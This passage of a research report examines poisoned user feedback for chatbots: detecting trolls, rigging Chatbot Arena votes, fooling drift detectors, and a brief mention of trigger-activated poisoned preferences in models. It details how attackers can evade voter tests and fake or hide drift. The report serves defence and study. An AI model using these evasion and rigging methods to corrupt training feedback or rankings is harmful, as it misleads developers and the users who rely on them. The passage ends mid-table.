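Draganov and colleagues tested direct questioning more independently by asking models about their favourite things and having another model judge whether anything seemed wrong. The judge flagged models with the simple version of the attack in every evaluation, but it also flagged an unpoisoned model in 30% of evaluations. At that rate, a company that checked 1,000 harmless subjects would get about 300 false alarms. Comparing each answer with the previous version's answer would therefore be more practical than judging it alone. Questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

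A company that finds that votes have poisoned its model on some subject can remove those votes and retrain from an earlier version, or try to correct the current model. *Misinformation Without Triggers* suggests that a corrected model should be tested on decisions that rely on the facts, as well as on the facts themselves. True statements restored the models' factual answers, but the decisions recovered less evenly. One corrected model made the right decision in 43 of 55 cases, and in all 55 when the researchers included the relevant fact in the question.

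## Trolls and vote rigging: finding dishonest voters without discarding honest ones

A company can remove poisoned votes only if it can tell which accounts cast them. Dishonest voters tend to disagree with everyone else, but so do honest people with unusual tastes and people whose preferences change before other people's do.

### From Tay to BlenderBot 3

Hostile users were a problem for public chatbots well before companies trained chatbots on thumbs ratings. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Microsoft withdrew Tay within a day because users had led it to post racist and abusive messages.

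In 2022 Meta let the American public talk to BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that paid reviewers judged 31% of people's messages in a sample to be poor. The reviewers judged 42% of those messages, or about 13% of the sample, to be rude or inappropriate. The rest had other problems, such as being off topic or making no sense, so a developer who wanted to learn from these conversations had to deal with careless messages as well as malicious ones.

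### Trust in a user and trust in a single label

Ju and colleagues, who worked at Meta, tested ways to learn from a mixture of helpful users and trolls, people who give bad feedback on purpose. In their experiments, users label messages as safe or unsafe, and a program learns to do the same. Their methods estimate how far to trust each label in three steps:

1. They divide the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, they train a model on the others and use it to predict the labels in the part left out.
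2. They give each label a trust score f, which is the probability the model assigned to the label the user chose.
3. They average f over the same user's other labels to get g, and combine the two as αf + (1 − α)g, where α sets how much the single label counts.

Suppose two users mark the same message as safe, but the model estimates only a 20% chance that it is, so f is 0.2 for both labels. If the first user's other labels average 0.9, the second's average 0.3, and α is 0.5, the combined scores are 0.55 and 0.25. A cut-off of 0.4 would keep the first user's label and discard the second's.

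The researchers started with 200 correctly labelled messages, assigned about ten to each simulated user, and made half of the users trolls. Ordinary trolls reversed 80% of their labels. "Gaslight trolls" supplied only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise, and labelled them all safe. The table gives the trained program's error rate on clean test data.

| Treatment of the training data | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | Gaslight trolls |
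|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove doubtful labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove doubtful users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove doubtful users, then doubtful labels | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Remove labels with a low combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove exactly the troll data | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Methods that considered users as well as labels worked best against ordinary trolls, whose repeated behaviour makes them detectable. Methods that only removed users did less well, partly because even trolls labelled some messages correctly. However, 46% of the examples that the most successful method removed were not troll data.

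None of the methods worked better against gaslight trolls than doing nothing. Ju and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled messages of the same kind. The poisoning experiments raised a similar concern about subjects on which a company receives little honest feedback.

The researchers also compared methods on 527 real messages to BlenderBot 3. Again, considering a user's other messages helped identify poor messages. But these users had not rated anything, so the test measured how well the methods recognised bad messages, not dishonest votes.

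All of these methods treat agreement with a model trained on everyone's labels as a sign of honesty. That is reasonable in an experiment where the helpers' labels are correct by design. But when people vote on which answer they prefer, two honest voters can disagree, and there may be no correct label.

### Testing a voter against earlier voters

Chiang and colleagues describe a test for anomalous voters on Chatbot Arena that works without a trained model. It compares each vote with past votes on the same two models. Let a vote be 0 if it favours the first model and 1 if it favours the second. For each new vote, the test calculates

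p = (1 + number of past votes at least as high) / (1 + number of past votes)

A small p means that few earlier voters chose as this one did. The test then combines the values from a user's first j votes with a method devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher:

M = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

If the user votes as earlier voters did, M should rarely exceed a limit taken from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. The test checks M at five random vote counts between 1 and 100, so that users can't behave well only when they are checked. Because there are five checks, each uses a fifth of the overall false-alarm rate.

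For example, suppose a pair has 99 past votes, of which 9 favour the second model. A new vote for the second model has a p of 10/100, or 0.10, and adds 4.6 to M. A vote for the first model has a p of 1 and adds nothing. With an overall false-alarm rate of 10%, the limit after five votes is 21.2. A voter who chose the second model in all five such battles would reach 23.0 and fail the test, while one who chose it in only four would reach 18.4 and pass.

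The test can miss a person who always votes for the same one of two evenly matched models. The limit is always above 2 per vote, and a vote adds more than 2 only if p is below about 37%. When the models are evenly matched, neither choice is unusual enough to have a p that low. Arena deliberately shows close matches more often because they are the hardest to rank. The formula as written also gives a p of 1 to every vote for the first model, however surprising, so a thorough check would have to run it in both directions.

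Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 25 users picked by hand for repetitive or meaningless questions, such as typing "hi" a hundred times, and 25 users who seemed normal. At the 10% setting, it flagged 13 of the first group, about half, and one of the second. The researchers say that the anomalous users it missed behaved normally some of the time. The paper's text reports a true positive rate of 90%, but that figure fits the share of flagged users who were anomalous (13 of 14), not the share of anomalous users who were flagged.

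Even 13 out of 14 would be too optimistic for a real site, where far fewer than half of the voters are likely to be anomalous. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 voters are dishonest and the test performs as it did in the trial. It would catch 520 of them and wrongly accuse 3,960 honest voters, so about 88% of the accused would be innocent. The true rate of false accusations could be much lower or higher, because the trial's estimate is based on one person out of 25.

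### How many votes it takes to move a ranking

Two teams estimated how easily someone could rig Arena's ranking. Both added dishonest votes to a copy of about 1.7 million past votes rather than to the live site. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, assumed an attacker could recognise the model they wanted to promote 95% of the time and would vote only when it appeared. Most battles involve other models, so the attacker had to start dozens of battles for each useful vote.

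*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could also raise a target model's ranking by voting in battles that don't include it. The Bradley-Terry formula fits all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can lower a rival's score and lift the target above it.

| Study | What the attacker does | Effect on the target | Dishonest votes | Battles started |
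|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Votes only when the target appears | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Votes only when the target appears | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | Votes only when the target appears | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| Min and colleagues | Promotes the target only when it appears | Up 4 places on average | (not given separately) | 20,000 |
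| Min and colleagues | Uses every battle | Up about 10 places on average | up to 20,000 | 20,000 |

Min and colleagues' figures in the table assume that the attacker always knows which models are competing. When the attacker didn't know the models in half of the battles, the gain from using every battle fell to between 4 and 6 places. Even 100,000 honest votes arriving at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. The targets started at around 92nd place on average, so these results are weak evidence about models near the top of the ranking.

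Rankings based on more votes are harder to rig. Using a set of about 100,000 Arena votes, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) found in *Leaderboard Hacking* that fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes could raise many models two or three places. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking now has more than 5 million votes, so a similar rise there might take up to 100,000 dishonest votes. In the poisoning experiments, by contrast, a fixed number of bad examples could stay effective as the honest data grew.

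A large vote total doesn't protect a new model's score, however. Arena lists a model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If a model has won half of 1,000 battles against equally strong opponents, 100 extra wins raise its win rate to 54.5% and its rating by about 32 points. The same 100 wins would add less than half a point to the rating of a model with 77,000 votes.

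A ranking can be fragile even if nobody attacks it. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the winner. In one set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two swapped the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In both votes, the second-placed version had lost to a model ranked below 40th. Changing the winner on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, required removing 92 of 3,355 votes.

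These are worst cases because the method looks for the most influential votes. Losing two at random would almost never matter. The first two models were also nearly tied. But the result shows a risk in cleaning data by removing surprising votes. Either of the two decisive votes may have come from somebody who sincerely preferred the weaker model's answer, and a filter for unlikely results would probably have discarded both.

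### What the defences achieved

Min and colleagues tested such a filter. It discarded votes against a model if, based on earlier results, that model had more than a 70% chance of winning. Attackers who used every battle still gained at least six places. Another defence suspended anyone who abstained or declared a tie a hundred times in a row. This removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying those votes.

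Statistical tests for unusual voters had a similar weakness. Huang, Nasr and colleagues could detect an attacker who voted at random whenever the target was absent, but not one who followed the public ranking in those battles. In Min and colleagues' simulation, replacing about a fifth of the dishonest votes with ordinary ones lowered detection to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%. Publishing a slightly incorrect ranking could make anyone who copies it stand out. Adding more noise to the ranking made copying easier to detect but made the ranking less accurate for everybody else.

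Huang, Nasr and colleagues conclude that a site can't fully stop a well-funded attacker, who could simply hire many people to vote, and should make attacks expensive instead. If an attack needs N actions and each account may take m of them, its cost is

(N / m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × cost of an action + cost of preparation

They estimate that preparation would cost $440, nearly the whole cost of an attack on an unprotected site. Suppose, using invented figures, that the site allows 20 actions per account and that an account with a verified phone number costs $5. The 18,000 battles needed to move a model from fifth to fourth would then require 900 accounts and cost $4,940, including preparation.

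When this study appeared in January 2025, Arena already had bot detection, rate limits and a check for malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHA tests. Its operators said at the time that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (30 April 2026), stresses outside scrutiny. Arena publishes its ranking code, some of its data and a log of changes to its methods, so anyone can check the calculations. But finding one person behind many votes requires information about voters, and the 140,000 conversations it released in 2025 don't identify the voters.

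### Why honest people fail the test

Huang, Nasr and colleagues state that the statistical tests assume honest users have similar preferences about models. Failing such a test means only that someone votes differently from earlier voters.

Suppose 90% of past voters preferred model A to model B. A few people then start using the models for a new kind of work, at which B is better, and prefer B in 60% of battles. Chiang and colleagues' test, applied after a hundred such votes, would flag more than nine in ten of these people, even though all their votes were sincere.

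Discarding these people's votes also hides the change the company needs to see. If a tenth of voters have changed in this way, B's true share of the vote has risen from 10% to 15%. Without their votes, the measured share stays at 10%, so the next people to change will look just as abnormal as the first. On Arena, where voters had become harsher towards unchanged models, a filter that enforced the standards of 2023 could have removed many of the voters whose votes showed this change.

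Comparing people only with recent voters would let the standard for normal voting change with public taste. But a patient attacker could also shift that standard by adding a few dishonest votes each week until they no longer looked unusual.

The test risks flagging honest voters in a permanent minority even if nobody's preferences change. It compares a vote with all past votes on the same models, regardless of language. When Chiang and colleagues described Arena, 77% of its conversations were in English, and most other languages each accounted for less than 2%. If most English speakers prefer model A but only model B writes good Hungarian, an honest Hungarian speaker will keep voting against the majority.

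Fleisig and colleagues' results suggest that such differences can be large. When they added copies of real Hungarian battles to their data, one model rose from 33rd place to 18th. They had picked the language that suited that model best, and some languages in the data had as few as twenty battles, so part of the effect may be chance. A site could compare Hungarian speakers with one another, but small groups have few past votes to compare, and a voter can always belong to a minority the site has not thought to separate.

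Fleisig and colleagues used the Hungarian battles to demonstrate a form of rigging that tests for dishonest voters would also miss. Somebody who wants to promote a model can distort the ranking by asking many questions in an area where it excels, even if they vote honestly. Giving each group of questions a fixed weight would limit the distortion without accusing anybody of dishonesty.

### Evidence that does not depend on the verdict

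A fairer investigation starts with signs that would look suspicious whichever way the accounts had voted. The users Chiang and colleagues picked by hand stood out for what they typed, not for which models they preferred. Other signs include accounts that share a device or payment method, votes that arrive at regular intervals, and long questions that many accounts copy word for word.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. Students in a class may share a network address, vote within the same ten minutes and paste in the same assignment. People also copy popular test questions from social media. A single sign is weak evidence when dishonesty is rare. Suppose 1% of accounts are dishonest, and a sign appears in half of them but in only 1% of honest accounts. An account with that sign has about a 34% chance of being dishonest. A second, independent sign of the same strength would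 raise this to 96%, but the signs in the classroom example are not independent, because the same lesson can produce all of them.

Collecting this evidence can intrude on honest users' privacy and exclude some of them. A company has to keep network addresses, device details or phone numbers to link accounts. It also has to keep and compare people's questions, which may be private, to find copied text. Phone checks exclude people without a number, and CAPTCHA tests can be difficult for people with poor sight. Blocking shared addresses can shut out a whole university, as well as people who use a VPN to avoid censorship.

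Requiring a login may also change the feedback. Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently once they are no longer anonymous. Some may stop asking personal questions and others may leave, in which case the company would have caused a change in the pool. If approval changed in the same week, the company would not know whether it had removed dishonest voters or lost honest ones. It could find out more by first requiring a login from a random half of visitors and comparing them with the rest.

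Fleisig and colleagues expect logins to make vote rigging harder because an attacker would need to coordinate many people. But they think rigging will still be hard to detect if a group shares the work or if each person casts only some votes dishonestly. Better evidence about accounts would therefore reduce false accusations more reliably than it would catch careful attackers.

### Applying this to the fall from 80% to 72%

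In the invented example, approval of an unchanged model fell by 8 points, and one explanation was that automatic downvotes had replaced a tenth of the votes. How easily the company could confirm this depends on how the attacker spread the false votes across accounts. If there were 10,000 votes, 1,000 would be false. If those came from twenty accounts with fifty votes each, every one of the accounts would have downvoted every answer it rated. An honest user who approves of only 30% of answers would have less than a one-in-ten-million chance of casting fifty downvotes in fifty votes.

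If the false votes came from a thousand accounts with one vote each, no account's record would look strange. Honest users would have cast 1,800 downvotes, so about 36% of all downvotes would be false, and nothing in the votes themselves would show which ones. The company would have to look for links between the accounts.

A real change in preferences can look more suspicious than this attack. If every user's approval rate fell from 80% to 72%, a typical user would approve of 36 answers out of 50 instead of 40, which is well within ordinary variation. Overall approval would also fall to 72% if a fifth of users dropped from 80% to 40% and the rest didn't change (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40). But each of those users would then approve of about 20 answers out of 50, and almost any test against past votes would flag them. Removing them would return approval to 80%, and the company might wrongly report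 that it had defeated an attack.

An attacker could imitate these users by approving of 40% of answers, but would then need to cast a fifth of all votes to produce the same fall, twice the share needed without the disguise. The company could check the accounts' earlier activity, since people whose preferences have changed usually have a history of ordinary use. But new users have no history, and an attacker can buy old accounts.

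Removing people who often press thumbs-down raises approval whether or not they are honest, so the recovery in approval is not evidence that the removed accounts were dishonest. The company should decide which accounts to exclude using evidence unrelated to how they voted, and only then recalculate the approval rate. It should also keep the excluded votes so it can restore them if an account turns out to be genuine.

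Suppose the company finds a group of linked accounts that cast 4% of the votes, all thumbs-down, and the remaining voters approve of 75% of answers. Overall approval would then be 72% (0.96 × 75 = 72), so those accounts would explain 3 points of the fall. The other 5 points could come from preference drift, pool change, noise, or dishonest accounts whose links the company has not found.

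## Drift detectors tested against deliberately faked drift

A company usually starts looking for dishonest accounts after noticing that its feedback has changed. Nobody can track approval rates on thousands of subjects by eye, so engineers use drift detectors, also called change detectors, which raise an alarm when the pattern in a stream of data changes. An attacker can exploit these programs because votes that imitate a change in taste can set off the same alarm as a real change.

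### A running total of rejections

One of the oldest detectors is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Suppose users normally reject 20 answers in every 100 votes, and the company wants to know quickly if that number rises to 28. After each batch of 100 votes, it adds the number of rejections to a running total and subtracts 24, which is halfway between the two rates. The total can't fall below zero. If xₜ is the number of rejections in batch t, the total is

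Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 24)

and the program raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. In this invented series, rejections rise to 28 from the fourth batch:

| Batch | Rejections | Difference from 24 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −4 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 19 | −5 | 0 |
| 4 | 28 | +4 | 4 |
| 5 | 28 | +4 | 8 |
| 6 | 28 | +4 | 12 |
| 7 | 28 | +4 | 16 |
| 8 | 28 | +4 | 20 (alarm) |

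The alarm goes off at the fifth batch after the rise. The last batch with a total of zero, here the third, gives an estimate of when the change began. Without the floor at zero, a hundred normal batches would lower the total to about −400, and the same rise would then take 105 batches to set off the alarm.

CUSUM requires a normal rate set in advance. Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, estimates it from the data. It keeps a window of recent votes and compares the average of the older votes with that of the newer votes at many dividing points. The window grows as long as the averages are similar. When they differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older votes. The newer votes then set the normal rate, even if an attacker cast some of them.

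### Speed and false alarms

Real counts vary from batch to batch, so the total will sometimes reach the alarm level by chance. A lower level gives earlier warnings but more false ones. The approximate figures below assume that votes are independent and that users reject 20% of answers until the rise.

| Alarm level | Batches to alarm, with 28 rejections in each | Average gap between false alarms |
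|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 150 batches |
| 12 | 3 | 1,000 batches |
| 20 | 5 | 40,000 batches |

A company that monitors 1,000 subjects, each with one batch a day, would get about seven false alarms a day at the lowest level and one every 40 days at the highest. If a few people cast many of the votes in a batch, the counts will vary more and false alarms will be more common.

CUSUM can also miss slow changes. On Chatbot Arena, the rejection rate for unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Starting from 20%, a rate rising that fast would take more than two months to pass 24%. A company that updated its normal rate every month would keep raising the threshold before rejections reached it, so the running total would never start to climb steadily.

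### The same trace from two causes

In the invented example, approval falls from 80% to 72%, so rejections rise from 20 to 28 per hundred votes. Either harsher users or automatic downvotes could cause that rise. In both cases, if every batch has 28 rejections, the running total goes 4, 8, 12, 16, 20.

Even a better detector could not find the cause of the change from these votes alone. When the automatic votes arrive at random, each recorded vote has a 28% chance of being a rejection under either explanation, so the two streams are statistically identical. The detector can show when the change happened, but the company needs other evidence, such as links between accounts, to explain it.

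An attacker can also hide a real change. Suppose the honest rejection rate has risen to 28%. Replacing a quarter of all votes with approvals lowers the recorded rate to 21%, which is too low for the total to climb. Hiding this change takes more votes than faking it because most votes are already approvals. A false rejection therefore usually replaces an approval, while a false approval often replaces another approval and changes nothing.

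In *Adversarially Robust Change Point Detection*, Li and Yu (2021) analysed how much contamination a detector can tolerate. Let κ be the size of the smallest change in the average, σ the usual spread of the data, ε the largest share an attacker controls, n the number of observations and L the shortest gap between changes. Up to a constant factor, no method can guarantee to find the changes when

κ/σ < √max(ε, log(n)/L)

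Longer stable periods reduce the second term, log(n)/L, but not ε, so past a certain point more data doesn't help and the attacker's share, ε, sets the limit.

Li and Yu used daily air-pollution readings from Beijing to show how faked drift can mislead a detector. An existing detector, designed to resist outliers, found two changes in the original data. After the researchers altered some readings to create a false change in January 2020, it found only the false one. Their own method found the same two changes in both the original and the altered data. It compares averages before and after each date, using an estimate of the average that extreme readings barely affect.

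This protection would not carry over well to votes, because a false pollution reading can be an outlier, while a dishonest thumbs-down looks like any other thumbs-down. A company could apply the method to the rejection rate in each batch, which would help against an attacker who floods a few batches but not against one who adds ten votes to every batch.

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that a detector comparing two adjacent windows of equal length will miss any pattern that repeats exactly once per window. If someone casts false votes every Monday, for example, any two consecutive seven-day windows each contain one Monday and have the same average. The pattern must already exist when monitoring begins, because the detector could notice its start. Combining detectors with different windows reduces the problem.

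The same blind spot can be useful. When Hinder and colleagues monitored water pressure for leaks, their detector reacted to weekends with one-day windows but mainly detected the leak with one-week windows. A company could likewise use one-week windows to ignore ordinary differences between weekday and weekend users.

### Poisoned examples and poisoned concepts

In *Adversarial concept drift detection under poisoning attacks for robust data stream mining*, Korycki and Krawczyk (2022) try to build a detector that follows real drift and resists faked drift. They distinguish attacks that corrupt single examples from attacks that plant a false concept, meaning a group of examples that follow a consistent rule.

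An attacker who corrupts single examples might reverse scattered labels. Korycki and Krawczyk expect this to slow a system's response to real drift, or to make the system fit the noise, but not to cause a false alarm. A planted concept is more dangerous because its examples are consistent with one another and don't look like outliers. It may cause the system to adapt to a change that never happened if it contradicts the current data, or to miss a real change if it repeats the old pattern.

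In chatbot feedback, reversing random votes would be an attack on single examples. Using many accounts to vote down every answer that contains a safety warning would plant a concept. The resulting votes would look much like those of users who had really lost patience with warnings.

### A detector that learns what normal data look like

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns which values tend to occur together. Its visible layer holds an example's features, a hidden layer holds a summary of them, and a third layer represents the label. Connections run between layers but never within one, which is the restriction in the name. The network assigns an energy E to every combination of values v, h and z in the three layers. The probability of a combination is

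P(v, h, z) = exp(−E(v, h, z)) / F

where F makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the connections so that combinations resembling the data have low energy and are therefore probable.

To check a new example, the network rebuilds its features and label from the hidden layer. The size of the mistake is the reconstruction error. In an invented case, an answer has two features with values 1 and 0, and the voter approves. The network rebuilds the features as 0.9 and 0.2 and gives approval a probability of 0.8 and rejection 0.2. The error is

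√(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.36

If the voter had rejected the same answer, the error would be 1.15, because the last two terms would each be 0.8². The error can therefore rise when people start rejecting different answers, even if the total number of rejections stays the same, and CUSUM would miss this change.

The detector averages this error over a batch and fits a line to recent averages to find their trend. It then runs a Granger causality test on the trends from successive batches to check whether the earlier trend helps to predict the later one. If it no longer does, the detector signals drift.

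Two changes make the detector more robust. The first limits how much examples with unusually large errors can affect training. The second adds a model of corrupted data to the energy function, along with gates that switch off visible units that seem affected. Both give less weight to data that look abnormal, but the network has no information about who supplied the data or why.

### What the tests found

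Korycki and Krawczyk used twelve data streams of 1 to 9.6 million examples. Six were artificial, and the others came from fields such as particle physics, protein structure and network security. Korycki and Krawczyk either randomly mislabeled 5 to 25% of the examples or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 examples each. In separate runs, they kept only 5 to 30% of the labels.

They compared their detector with five others, all of which use statistics such as error rates or the distance between errors. Each detector triggered updates to the same kind of classifier, and the researchers measured how well the classifier's accuracy held up as the attacks grew. The table shows averages calculated from the published scores for the twelve streams. Higher scores are better.

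| Detector | Wrong labels | False concepts | False concepts, few labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest rival (EDDM) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Strongest rival (WSTD) | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Robust Boltzmann machine | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.66 |

The robust detector had the best score on every stream. Without its two protections, the limit on unusual examples and the gates, it did only slightly better than its rivals. The limit helped more against wrong labels, and the gates helped more against false concepts.

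The scores are hard to interpret beyond this ranking. Korycki and Krawczyk define their measure as the share of performance lost, which would make lower values better, but they treat higher values as better throughout. They also don't report how many alarms were false or how late the correct ones came. The results are evidence that a classifier stays more accurate with this detector, but they don't show how often the detector separates a real change from a faked one.

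The attacks also did not adapt to the detector. The wrong labels were random, and a standard data generator produced the false concepts. These concepts supplied at most 25,000 examples, or 2.5% of the shortest streams. Korycki and Krawczyk report that classifiers using the rival detectors did worse than random guessing under the heaviest of these attacks, which is a surprisingly large effect for so little false data.

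### When a patient attacker would succeed

The detector relies on Korycki and Krawczyk's assumption that real drift will become increasingly common as the stream continues, while attacks will come and go and make up a small share of the data. The tests fit this assumption, since each false concept lasted only 250 examples.

An attacker who knew about the assumption could start with one false vote in every hundred, slowly increase to ten, and continue for months. If the votes all followed one rule, they would form a concept that was becoming more common, as real drift is supposed to. The network would also train on them, so its reconstruction error would fall as it learned the false pattern. The tests included wrong labels that continued throughout the stream and false concepts that followed a rule, but no attack that combined the two.

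If a company waits longer before adapting to an apparent change in preferences, an attacker needs more votes to fake one, but the wait doesn't reveal whether the change is fake. If the company acts only on changes that last for 50 batches, an attacker who casts ten votes per batch needs 500 votes. Honest users whose preferences have changed also have to wait 50 batches before the company adapts.

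The assumption can fail for honest users too. Students who use a chatbot mainly before exams are a small group whose votes come and go, so a detector that treats brief, unusual patterns as attacks might ignore their votes. The assumption is more reasonable when accounts are expensive or when the attacker wants quick results, such as a better ranking before a product launch.

More detailed data may help to narrow down the cause. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, by Barboza (2026), simulates changes in different parts of the process that produces the data and finds that they leave different patterns. These patterns could help to tell natural causes apart, but an attacker can study the pattern of a real change and copy it.

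### Changing the predictions to test for one cause

A detector can identify the cause of drift more reliably if it intervenes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's own predictions are changing the data it receives. The method divides examples into groups and gives every example in a group the same prediction, regardless of what the model would have predicted. After a set number of examples, it swaps the predictions. If the mix of incoming examples changes along with the swaps, the predictions are probably the cause, because an outside trend would be unlikely to follow the same schedule.

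A company could test for induced drift in a similar way, by alternating between two styles of answer for randomly chosen users and checking whether their preferences shift to match. But a positive result would not rule out attackers, because anyone who changes their votes in response to the model's answers could produce it, whether they were honest or not.

The method also raises false alarms more often than its settings suggest. Gower-Winter and colleagues set the statistical test at a 1% significance level, but it reported a nonexistent influence in 0 to 20% of runs, depending on the experiment. They used artificial data and real data to which they had added the effect.

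### Recent work on language models

No published study appears to have tested a drift detector against faked changes in votes about language models. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked drift detectors in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, but those detectors monitored software for malware. *CHASM* (2026) tested a new change detector with random outliers, which are easier to resist than a planned attack.

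Research on preferences mostly assumes that the feedback is honest. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2022) analyses a program that repeatedly chooses two options and learns which one wins, while the chances of winning change at unknown times. This is similar to voting between two answers, but the analysis treats every lasting change in the votes as a change in preferences. *ARF-RLHF* (2025) describes a training method that follows changing preferences, and tests it by switching to different data every 500 steps. The method followed the experimenters' switches, which is no evidence that it would resist a switch created by an attacker.

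*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) detects drift from what people say rather than by counting votes. Its "preference drift detector" is a prompt that asks a language model whether a comment states a changed preference, with phrases such as "used to like X, but" as clues. This can distinguish a change of mind from new information, but anyone could fake a change of mind by typing such a phrase.

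### Why votes on language models are harder to monitor

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, proposes monitoring deployed models with change detection and lists the user feedback loop as one place where drift can occur. This is hard to apply to votes, partly because votes are sparse. If people send 500 messages a day about one subject and vote on 1% of the answers, a batch of 100 votes takes 20 days to collect, and the five-batch delay in the CUSUM example becomes 100 days. At its pace of one version every five hours, Cursor would release 480 versions in that time.

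People also choose whether to vote. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a hypothetical product where 5% of interactions get a thumbs-up and 10% a thumbs-down. Measured approval is 33%, but half of the answers could be satisfactory if 10% of satisfied users and 20% of dissatisfied users vote. If satisfied users then became half as likely to vote, measured approval would fall to 20%, and a drift detector would raise an alarm although nobody's opinion of the answers had changed.

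Votes also lack a correct answer to check against. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, another 2026 study, supplements scarce human labels with labels from a second model. This method detected a decline in question answering sooner, particularly when the second model was more accurate. For preferences, however, the second model's labels would have to reflect what users want now. If the model kept applying fixed standards, its labels could hide the change the company was looking for.

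Finally, the model may change between batches, which can set off an alarm even though the users are the same. A company knows when it releases a version, but it may not know about every change made by an outside host. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes an inexpensive check that repeatedly requests a single token and compares the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. The researchers ran it every hour for more than four months on 189 services from 10 providers and found likely changes at several of them, but had no independent record to confirm most of these changes. Restarting the running total after each change avoids comparing different models, but with a new version every five hours and a batch every 20 days, the total would never include more than one batch. The company would need a frozen reference to collect enough votes on the same answers.

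## Following a change: discounting old votes and forgetting selectively

A drift detector can show that votes have changed, but the company still has to decide how far the new votes should override the old ones. One approach reduces the influence of every vote as it ages. Another keeps most of what a system has learned about a user and revises only the parts that have begun to give bad predictions. Researchers have tested both on changes they simulated, so the results show how well each method follows a change that is known to have occurred.

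### Discounting votes by age

Ordinary DPO gives a vote from last year the same weight as one from yesterday. If preferences have reversed in between, the older votes will outnumber the newer ones for a long time, and the model will keep following the old preference. Son and colleagues propose NS-DPO (non-stationary DPO), which uses the Bradley-Terry formula but lets an answer's score change over time, so that r(x, a) becomes r(x, a, t).

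The aim is to learn the scores that hold now, at time T. For each vote i, let hᵢ be the DPO score of the answer the voter chose minus the score of the one they rejected. NS-DPO minimises

Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) × [−log σ(hᵢ)], where σ(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−h))

The part in square brackets is the ordinary DPO loss. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly votes lose weight. With γ at 0.95, a vote from the latest period has a weight of 1, one from ten periods earlier has a weight of 0.60, and one from fifty periods earlier has a weight of 0.08. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

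Developers don't need to discount old votes after every kind of drift. Voters on Chatbot Arena rejected more answers in 2024 but kept preferring the same ones, so a developer would have no reason to discount old pairwise votes, the only kind that NS-DPO uses.

### What the guarantee assumes

Son and colleagues do not assume that preferences change smoothly. They describe the preferences in each period by a list of numbers, θₜ, and assume only that the total movement stays within a budget B:

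‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B

Preferences can use up the budget in one jump or in many small steps. On this assumption, the paper limits the model's regret, which is how much less reward it earns under present preferences than the best possible model would. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit is

d × √B / n^(1/4)

where n is the number of votes and d the number of features that describe an answer. With B fixed, halving the limit takes 16 times as many votes. Standard methods need only four times as many when preferences never change.

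Collecting votes for longer doesn't always help. The number of votes grows in proportion to the number of periods, but if preferences keep changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion too. The limit then rises with time instead of falling.

A developer must also know B to choose γ, because the proof sets

1 − γ = √(B / (d × T))

Four times as much drift therefore calls for doubling 1 − γ, for example by lowering γ from 0.95 to 0.90. A lower γ reduces the error from outdated votes but leaves the model with less data. When γ is 0.95, 10,000 votes spread evenly over 100 periods give about as much statistical precision as 3,850 equally weighted votes.

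The proof covers simplified models whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. It also assumes that every vote is an honest sample of preferences at the time, so it offers no protection against false votes.

### Three simulated changes of taste

In their main experiments, Son and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on votes they had spread over 100 periods. They measured how often the trained model gave a higher score to the answer that current preferences favour.

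| Data | Simulated change | Result |
|---|---|---|
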